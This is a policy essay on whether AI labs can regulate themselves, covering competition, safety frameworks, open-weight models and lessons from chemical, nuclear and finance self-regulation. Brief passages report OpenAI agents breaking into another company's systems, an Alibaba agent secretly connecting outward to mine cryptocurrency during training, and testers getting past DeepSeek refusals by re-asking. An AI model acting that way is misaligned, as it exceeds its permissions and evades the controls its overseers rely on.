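These decisions are good evidence that companies will sometimes be careful without a binding pact, but weaker evidence that the restraint would last. OpenAI acted just after its agents had broken into another company's systems, when a second breach could have driven away customers and investors and led to regulation. In the game's terms, the incident had lowered *c*, the reward for cutting corners alone. Concern for the public may also have played a part, and Askell and colleagues regard purely profit-driven companies as a worst case. But the pauses with a known length lasted weeks, and a year's delay while a rival took the lead would be a much harder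 test.

In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure was too intense for one laboratory to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Amodei's September plan reflected the same view. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the only step Anthropic promised to take by itself was to let outside evaluators in. That lets others check the company's work but doesn't slow it down, and the steps that would do so depended on rivals and governments. Anthropic's six-week delay goes slightly further than that promise.

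OpenAI gives a similar reason for wanting common standards. At the end of November, it said its pause had hurt its competitive position and that it had made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards, InfoCom reported. OpenAI believes common standards would let companies keep building stronger models without putting the more careful companies at a disadvantage. Its *People must remain in control of the future* also defends competition on the grounds that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The two positions are compatible because companies can agree on minimum standards and still compete on everything else.

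### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI called the first version of its safety framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), a living document. When it revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

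The full clause is narrower than that summary. It applies when another developer's system has reached one of the framework's two danger levels. A "High" ability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" ability opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released or developed such a system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards for that kind of ability, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets three conditions:

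- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If anyone can already download a model that helps novices make a biological weapon, OpenAI's refusal to offer similar help protects few people and may send honest biologists to the less careful supplier. But each company can make this argument about its own small contribution to the risk, even if the contributions add up to a large one. A second unprotected model may also give a novice help that the first one couldn't.

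The requirement to stay above the rival prevents the worst kind of spiral, but it still lets the least careful developer set the standard. Suppose one could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and four companies with identical clauses are all at 9. None can invoke its clause in response to the others, so all four stay at 9. Then a fifth developer releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. The clauses then allow all four to drop to just above 3, provided each judges that its own reduction adds little risk.

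OpenAI would also have to know a lot about its rivals' safeguards to use the clause properly. In November it said it didn't know whether other laboratories kept comparable standards, which suggests that it often lacks this knowledge. If it takes the word "rigorously" seriously, it will rarely be able to invoke the clause, except perhaps in response to open-weight models that it can test itself. But OpenAI decides what counts as rigorous without needing any outsider to agree.

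The clause may change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, Axios reported. On 1 September, OpenAI was still judging its Astra model by the existing framework, according to its *Path to Astra*. It does not appear to have released a new version by early December.

The Future of Life Institute found that several companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on competitors. How much such a condition weakens a promise depends on what a rival must do to trigger it, who confirms that this has happened, how far the company may then lower its standards, and whether it must tell the public. A company that says only that it will take competitors into account leaves all four unspecified. OpenAI's clause specifies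 them, although OpenAI itself judges whether the condition has been met.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would still stop, whatever its rivals did, if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition is very hard to meet, because a company can believe that safe AI is possible in principle even when its latest model is dangerous.

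### The race to the top

Amodei agrees that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that it can also improve safety. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. When a recruit accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and calls this a "Race to the Top".

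Suppose that in the two-company game, whenever only one company is careful, it gains recruits and customers worth 1.5 points from the careless one. The careful company then gets 2.5 points instead of 1, and the careless one gets 2.5 instead of 4. Being careful now scores higher whatever the rival does. A careful company gets 3 points rather than 2.5 if its rival is careful, and 2.5 rather than 2 if its rival is careless. Any shift worth more than 1 point is enough to make being careful the better choice in both cases.

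But recruits and customers can react only to what they know about. They can read a published safety framework but can see little of how a company protects its model weights. Competition for talent should therefore improve the visible practices most, and these may not be the most important ones.

There is some evidence that developers copy one another's safety practices. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that its reports on models' abilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. After Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, Altman said that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Neither case shows that recruits were the reason. OpenAI may have found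 Anthropic's reports useful, and after the Hugging Face breach it needed to reassure people whether or not Anthropic had acted first.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, replied that Anthropic is running two races at once. It tries to build the most capable models so that it can pull other developers towards better practices, but this also gives its rivals a reason to speed up. Amodei admits that the approach works better for a company in the lead and that being ahead accelerates the field. But he also says that it works to some extent from behind, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to accelerate the field by leading. Mowshowitz finds the tradeoff particularly bad because he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate.

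Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but doubts that what candidates say about safety is always accurate. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices, so rivals may overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. That mistake may still be good for safety, at least until the rivals notice it. Mowshowitz also reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. If so, OpenAI has copied a weaker practice than the one Anthropic announced.

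OpenAI's hurry to release ChatGPT ahead of Anthropic's chatbot supports Mowshowitz's argument, because that release set off much of the race that followed. Armstrong and colleagues' model also supports it, since the leader in the model takes fewer precautions when a strong new competitor narrows its lead. But the model has no recruits or customers who reward safety, so it leaves out the effect that Amodei is relying on.

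Neither side has shown which effect is larger. Amodei claims that Anthropic makes AI less risky than it would be if the company did not exist, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Records from OpenAI or Google could still help settle the question by showing whether managers adopted a practice because recruits had cited it, and whether they brought a release forward because of an Anthropic model. It would also help to know whether rivals copy expensive practices, such as delaying a model, as readily as cheap ones, such as publishing a report.

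The argument about leading is easier to test, because Anthropic has not always been ahead. If rivals copied its practices about as often when its models were behind, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing much influence. Its six-week delay is another test. Comparable new delays at OpenAI and Google would support Amodei's argument if internal records cite Anthropic's example. If the two companies use the time to catch up instead, Anthropic will have received the careful company's payoff of 1.

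## Developers that refuse, sign in part or were never asked

A developer outside an agreement can put the same pressure on a careful company as a rival that breaks its word. But outsiders aren't always careless, and some companies that sign are. A developer counts here as less careful if it does one or more of the following:

- publishes no safety framework
- releases models without reporting how it tested them
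- has safeguards that fail to stop serious misuse
- responds slowly when its models do harm

Mistral signed in Seoul and Paris but has published no framework. Amazon and Microsoft have published frameworks but did not sign the White House Accord, although Jeff Bezos and Satya Nadella attended the meeting. The six companies that signed were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Hindustan Times.

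### xAI and the Grok images

xAI signed the Seoul commitments and the accord, and Elon Musk publicly backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Its safety framework is much weaker than those signatures suggest. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that it does not say who makes decisions and sets up no body to advise, audit or oversee them. It also has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. If tests showed that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, nobody at xAI would have a stated duty to hold the model back. The reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

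In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Musk's social network X could give xAI's chatbot, Grok, photographs of real people, including children, and ask it to undress them. Researchers cited by the institute estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children.

On 4 January, the company warned that users who made illegal content would face consequences. Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X the next day and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Ofcom then opened a formal investigation. On 15 January, the company said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Investigators found that people could still make such images in the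 separate Grok app and post them on X. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still hosted explicit AI-generated images.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. European law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, but none of its three reports so far has mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026.

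The scandal probably did not break xAI's Seoul promise, which lets each company decide which severe risks its thresholds cover. But it is strong evidence of weak safeguards and a slow response. xAI restricted the feature amid a public outcry, ten days after Ofcom first contacted X. Pressure from the regulator or the public may have prompted the change, but there is no sign that any of xAI's voluntary commitments did.

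### Meta's case against a joint slowdown

Meta has a better record than xAI but has been far more sceptical of coordination. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei published his plan, Mark Zuckerberg argued that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He wrote that people won't use agents that fail to do what they ask, so laboratories already have a strong reason to make their models behave as intended (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

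Zuckerberg also pointed out that companies are liable if their systems cause harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. He supported independent evaluators and wanted more of them (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He said Meta had committed most of its computing power to products that serve people, and that other laboratories could do the same instead of racing to build AI that improves itself.

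Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down* reported that Zuckerberg had also objected to government limits earlier, arguing that any policy delaying American releases, "even by a month", could help foreign models race ahead.

The argument about customers holds when they are the ones harmed, since a company has every reason to fix an agent that deletes its customers' files. But the harm can also fall on other people. Grok did what its users asked, and the victims were the people in the photographs. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will also prefer the model that gives it. Liability covers some of these cases, though a victim first has to trace the harm to the company and win in court.

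Meta's delay is evidence that a company can slow down alone, but the only account of it comes from Meta. The rest of its record is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised its newer safety framework for explaining in more detail how disasters might happen, and noted that Meta pays outsiders to find flaws that could lead to catastrophic harm. They also found that the framework does not disclose thresholds and gives the board no power over releases. Court filings unsealed in January 2026 alleged that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to romantic and sexual chatbots despite staff warnings. Meta called the state's account inaccurate and selective.

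On 29 September, two weeks after his post, Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord and called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the reviewers' reports

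None of this requires a company to slow down, so signing was consistent with Zuckerberg's main argument, but it was less consistent with Meta's reported position on standards. Four days earlier, ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) had described Zuckerberg as rejecting industry-wide coordination on standards, yet the accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop some. He may have changed his mind, preferred to help write the standards, or found it awkward to refuse the president.

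Jensen Huang of Nvidia also signed, two weeks after saying that companies with safe products should "run as fast as they can". Reluctant companies may therefore accept checks on their work more readily than limits on their speed. But the agreement leaves out the measure that Amodei considered most urgent.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu

The Seoul text lists the companies that signed but not those the organisers invited, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot refused or were never asked. All three are still subject to Chinese law, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have also signed the Chinese alliance's commitments.

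DeepSeek has published no safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that its models did poorly on safety benchmarks. In early 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million records, including users' chats. DeepSeek listed no security contact, so the researchers had to guess employees' email addresses. The database was closed within about half an hour of their messages, but DeepSeek never replied.

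Alibaba has no published framework either, but it has been more open about its models' faults. During a training run, one of its AI agents opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency without being told to. Alibaba's firewall detected this before the research team did. The researchers described the incident in a paper, and the institute's reviewers thought the company had handled it properly. The reviewers also found Alibaba's safety benchmark results better than they had expected.

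The institute doesn't grade Moonshot, so the best evidence comes from tests of its Kimi K3 model. British and American government institutes found in July 2026 that K3's safeguards did not block work on cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting known flaws in Chrome, while leading American models averaged 76%. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. K3 was less capable than those models, but unlike them, it was available to the public without such safeguards.

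Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. It answered the institute's questionnaire, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and the reviewers found it more open than other Chinese developers. Its chief executive has endorsed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. But Zhipu has never published the safety framework it promised, and its overall score is almost the same as Alibaba's. The reviewers thought both scores largely reflected Chinese regulation.

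### What the outsiders object to

Developers of open-weight models argue that publishing a model spreads power and lets outsiders examine it. Mistral signed in Seoul but makes this argument against the institute's grades. It told Axios that customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

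Some of the benefits of open weights are well established. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to the developer, and researchers can study the model's inner workings. The developer can't withdraw the model from people who depend on it. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mistral's point about customers is weaker, because customers who can add safety controls can also remove them.

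Distrust of rules written by market leaders is also reasonable, because large companies can write requirements that they already meet and that a small rival can't afford. This is a good reason to let outsiders help write the rules, but it doesn't explain why a developer would release a model without publishing its own safety tests.

Chinese state media objected to Amodei's September plan on different grounds. *China Daily* compared the plan to a club that writes its rules before saying whom it will invite, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The newspaper added that a framework without China would not really be global. In his essay, Amodei had also written that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead.

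I find this objection persuasive, though a state newspaper has its own reasons for making it. DeepSeek has little reason to accept limits from companies that hope the same plan will keep it behind. The Western companies also need its cooperation. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported the option of a pause, but both made a pause conditional on developers in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. An agreement that Chinese developers won't join cannot meet that condition.

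### Why open-weight models are harder to control

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse, ban users, improve filters or withdraw the model. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 because customers reached it through systems Anthropic controlled.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses those options permanently. Before release, it can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. If a government ordered the developer to delete its copy, the copies on thousands of other computers would remain.

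Some safeguards fail even without such changes. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused tasks involving cyberattacks, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On tasks that both V4-Pro and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5 solved every time, V4-Pro cost an average of $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

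The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones gives defenders some time to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had private models at those levels earlier, which would make the true gap longer.

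Amazon belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed in Seoul, so open-weight release is not only a problem with outsiders.

The gap is longer for cyberattacks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 led open-weight models in this field and matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that first appears in a public closed model in December 2026 will be available to download by about July 2027. The careful developer's safeguards will have delayed its misuse, and how much that delay helps depends on how defenders use it.

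Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

### How much risk one outsider can leave

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. Four sign an agreement and cut their risk from 2% to 0.5% each, while the fifth does not sign and has a 5% risk.

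To find the chance of at least one disaster, multiply the chances that each developer avoids one and subtract the result from 1:

- Before the agreement: 1 − (0.98⁴ × 0.95) = 12.4%
- After the agreement: 1 − (0.995⁴ × 0.95) = 6.9%

The agreement nearly halves the total risk even though the most dangerous developer ignores it, so a pact can be worthwhile even if some developers don't join.

But most of the remaining risk comes from the outsider. If the four signatories somehow cut their own risk to zero, the total would fall only to 5%. Persuading the outsider to cut its risk from 5% to 3% would do slightly more, bringing the total to 4.9%. Once the signatories have taken the easier precautions, they may do more good by helping the outsider than by improving their own safeguards further.

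The agreement might also increase the risk from the outsider. If the signatories release models more slowly, the outsider may gain customers and money, and so build more dangerous models sooner. It would then be a free rider, a company that gains from others' restraint without practising it. In this example, the risk from the outsider would have to reach about 10.6% to cancel the agreement's whole benefit.

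Real risks are not independent. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and a criminal whom one company blocks may move to another. If so, the signatories' safeguards prevent fewer disasters than expected from the sum. But if the signatories publish a safety method that the outsider adopts, the outsider's risk falls too.

### What can reach a developer that won't join

Large customers could put pressure on a developer without a safety framework by refusing to buy from it, but they may not want more safeguards. In the clearest recent case of customer pressure, in February 2026, the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing any lawful use of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered commanders to remove its products within 180 days. Anthropic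 sued instead of giving way. Customers may also have less leverage over developers of open-weight models, because people can download those models without buying anything from the developer.

Chip suppliers have more leverage, because training a frontier model takes many advanced chips. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The American government restricts sales of the best chips to China, but Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips barred from export there (Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*). Moonshot had not responded. Either the controls failed to keep those chips from Moonshot, or the company built a strong model without them.

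Export controls also limit how much a developer can build without requiring it to build carefully. A supplier could instead sell chips only to developers that test their models, and a cloud company could set the same condition for renting out computers. We found no case of either. A supplier that did so alone would lose sales to its competitors, much as a careful developer does.

App stores could remove an app with weak safeguards. Removal might have helped in January 2026, when people were using the separate Grok app to get around the new limits on X. No clear case came to light of an app store forcing an AI developer to strengthen its safeguards against misuse, and stores can't control model weights that people download elsewhere.

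Insurers could charge careless developers more, or refuse to cover them. Again, we found no real case of this. Insurance would probably work best on developers with customers and property in countries where victims can sue. It would have little effect on a company that doesn't buy cover or that foreign courts can't reach.

Anyone can use published safety methods, including companies that distrust the people who wrote them. Cisco, for example, has released open-weight models called Antares that look for security flaws in code, The Next Web reported. A developer or a hospital can use them without joining a partnership or revealing anything to a rival. But careless developers may not use a tool just because it is available, and there is no public evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot has changed a release because of a method published by a Western company.

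All these routes are weaker against open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that nobody could enforce a ban on them and that it would be better to prepare for a world where powerful models are free and have no safeguards. The argument is strongest for existing models, since a government may still be able to influence a developer before its next release.

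Preparation can target specific weaknesses. The Firefox attacks relied on the delay between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users. Browser makers can shorten that delay without the agreement of Zhipu or any other developer.

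## What self-regulation did in chemicals, nuclear power and finance

Chemical makers, nuclear operators and stockbrokers set up bodies to police themselves long before AI developers did. The chemical industry's programme offers the best evidence of what such bodies achieve, because researchers could compare the companies that joined it with the many that did not.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

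In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the whole industry because most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*).

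The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety rules. It began in the mid-1980s and had versions in 45 countries by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989 and required all members to take part. The American version had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

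The codes specified what kinds of work companies should do, but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. A company could comply by redesigning its factories or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year in a report signed by its chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one.

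### Who joined, and whether they polluted less

American law requires factories to report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to a public database. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 did by 1996. The rest of the industry served as the comparison group.

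A pound of arsenic is much more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so the researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and branch of the industry. A paint factory, for instance, counted as dirty only if it polluted more than other paint factories of its size.

Companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were dirty by this measure or worked in a dirtier branch of the industry. Large and well-known companies, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, were also more likely to belong. This pattern is evidence of adverse selection, in which a lax programme tends to attract the companies that most need its good name. Membership also gave companies some protection after an accident, because they could point to it as a sign that they had followed accepted practice.

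The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than other companies after the program began. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2.

This doesn't prove that the programme made its members worse, since a dirty company may join because it finds pollution hard to cut, and would have improved slowly anyway. King and Lenox therefore also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies had changed status, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not noticeably speed up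 its members' progress.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with the problem differently, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that influenced a company's decision to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying, such as the situation of the company's other plants. Suppose Dow Chemical has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local political pressure. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it must do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins for that reason, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana.

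By this method, Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. That would cancel about four years of the industry's usual progress. The method assumes, for example, that Dow doesn't use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana. If Dow did, the programme would look better than it was, so in this example the weakness could not explain the bad result.

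The size of the increase is less certain than the lack of improvement. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working version of the study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, covered fewer plants and found no average reduction in pollution relative to plant size. Only some of its methods showed an increase in air pollution, of 7–9%.

### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

The same two researchers reached a much more favourable result on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 chemical plants over the same years. According to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these per 100 plants each year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. This difference alone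 doesn't show that membership was harmful, because more dangerous plants may have been more likely to belong.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers used a federal rule that forced some companies to cut certain hazardous air pollutants. Joining cost these companies less because the law already required much of the work. But equipment that cleans air before it leaves a factory should have little effect on whether a worker falls or a tank explodes. The rule therefore changed which companies joined without directly changing how many accidents they had.

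On this basis, Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 members' plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. This estimate is hard to take at face value because it implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate elsewhere. The slides show that the result met only a loose standard of statistical significance, and that the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. A simpler comparison of similar plants gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100, though it cannot account for differences between plants that the data don't record. Both methods suggest that the programme prevented some accidents, but the smaller estimate is more plausible.

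Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by each improvement's costs and benefits to a company. Preventing accidents lowers insurance and legal costs, and managers can do a lot to prevent them just by paying attention. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign the safety reports and face their peers at quarterly meetings. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment and brings a company little profit if the pollution is legal.

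AI developers also have stronger reasons to prevent some harms than others. A company already has good reason to stop its agents from deleting customers' files, and a pact may help by getting its managers to pay attention. It has much less reason to hold back a profitable model that might help a stranger attack a hospital. The chemical industry's record suggests that a pact without penalties won't change whether the company releases such a model.

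### Programmes that expelled members

If a programme never expels anyone, a careless company risks little by joining. Lenox and Nash tested whether expulsion changes who joins by comparing four trade associations' programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) suggests that sanctions explain the difference. The programmes that avoided disproportionately attracting polluters had expelled members for breaking the rules, and the others had not.

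The chemical distributors' association began its own programme in 1991 and had outside auditors check its members. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that it expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to have their written policies reviewed, and later expelled another nine for refusing on-site inspections. The association keeps the companies' names secret, which makes expulsion less embarrassing.

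The distributors accepted these inspections because the big chemical makers that supplied them were already demanding audits, as Responsible Care required. One shared inspection was simpler than a separate one for each supplier, and a distributor that refused might lose business. *New Self-Governance* describes similar pressure from large retailers and manufacturers in industries such as coffee, lumber and artificial DNA.

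Four programmes are too few to show that expulsion alone made the difference, because the industries and their customers also differed. In textiles, for example, participating companies tended to supply brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes. Cleaner companies might join such a programme to please their customers, whether or not it expelled anyone.

Responsible Care later became stricter. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry answered its critics that year by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every participant needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that participants had become more likely to have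 management systems that reduced toxic waste. This assessment is encouraging but not neutral, because King's own research had helped to prompt the reforms.

### Nuclear inspections and Peach Bottom

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees calls INPO's record a surprising success for self-regulation. The title reflects the operators' belief that a serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

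The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes people who run plants for other companies, watches the staff at work, interviews them and checks records. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The grades are not public, but chief executives learn one another's at a private annual meeting, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face colleagues whose businesses that plant endangers. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets rates.

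The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of this pressure. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the fault lay with senior management and that its recovery plan was inadequate. The company's chief executive and president left in 1988, and the plant restarted in 1989.

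INPO could identify the problem but had to rely on the regulator to close the plant. The closure gave the owner much more reason to listen to INPO. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and report that INPO has twice given its findings to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

The evidence that INPO worked is weaker than its reputation suggests. Rees relied on well over a hundred interviews and extensive research, but had no similar American plants outside INPO for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in industries with few companies, where nearly all join at once. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is unclear how much of the improvement INPO caused.

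### Finance: a private body with public powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers and for themselves. It is a private non-profit organisation, but its authority comes from federal law. In 1938, Congress allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator, and discipline their members. At first membership was optional, and some large sellers of mutual funds did not join. In 1983, Congress required nearly all firms that deal with the public to join one. FINRA took over the role in 2007.

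A chemical company could leave Responsible Care and go on making chemicals, but a broker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop serving the public. FINRA examines firms' records and can fine them, suspend their staff or expel them. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties, and a firm that loses its appeal can go to court. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, so even a body with FINRA's legal authority may need the government's agreement to impose its heaviest penalty.

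FINRA has often failed to use its powers well. It punished very few investment bankers between January 2008 and June 2013, despite the financial crisis in those years. Its members fund it, which gives it a reason to avoid upsetting the largest of them. FINRA and its predecessor also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage repeatedly without uncovering his fraud, which collapsed in December 2008. Madoff ran the fraud through an advisory business outside FINRA's authority. The SEC did have authority over that business but also missed the fraud, despite several detailed warnings, which shows that a second regulator helps only if it does its own checking.

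The table compares the three programmes, with Responsible Care as it was before the reforms.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | About a tenth of US chemical companies, with a third of the plants | Every operator of a US nuclear power plant | Nearly every US broker-dealer that serves the public |
| Who checks | The company itself, with optional outside reviews from 1994 | Teams that include staff from other operators | FINRA's examiners |
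| What a bad result can bring | Pressure from other members | Pressure from other members, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| Government's role | Regulates pollution but does not enforce the codes | Can close a plant | Approves rules and reviews penalties |

### How AI development compares

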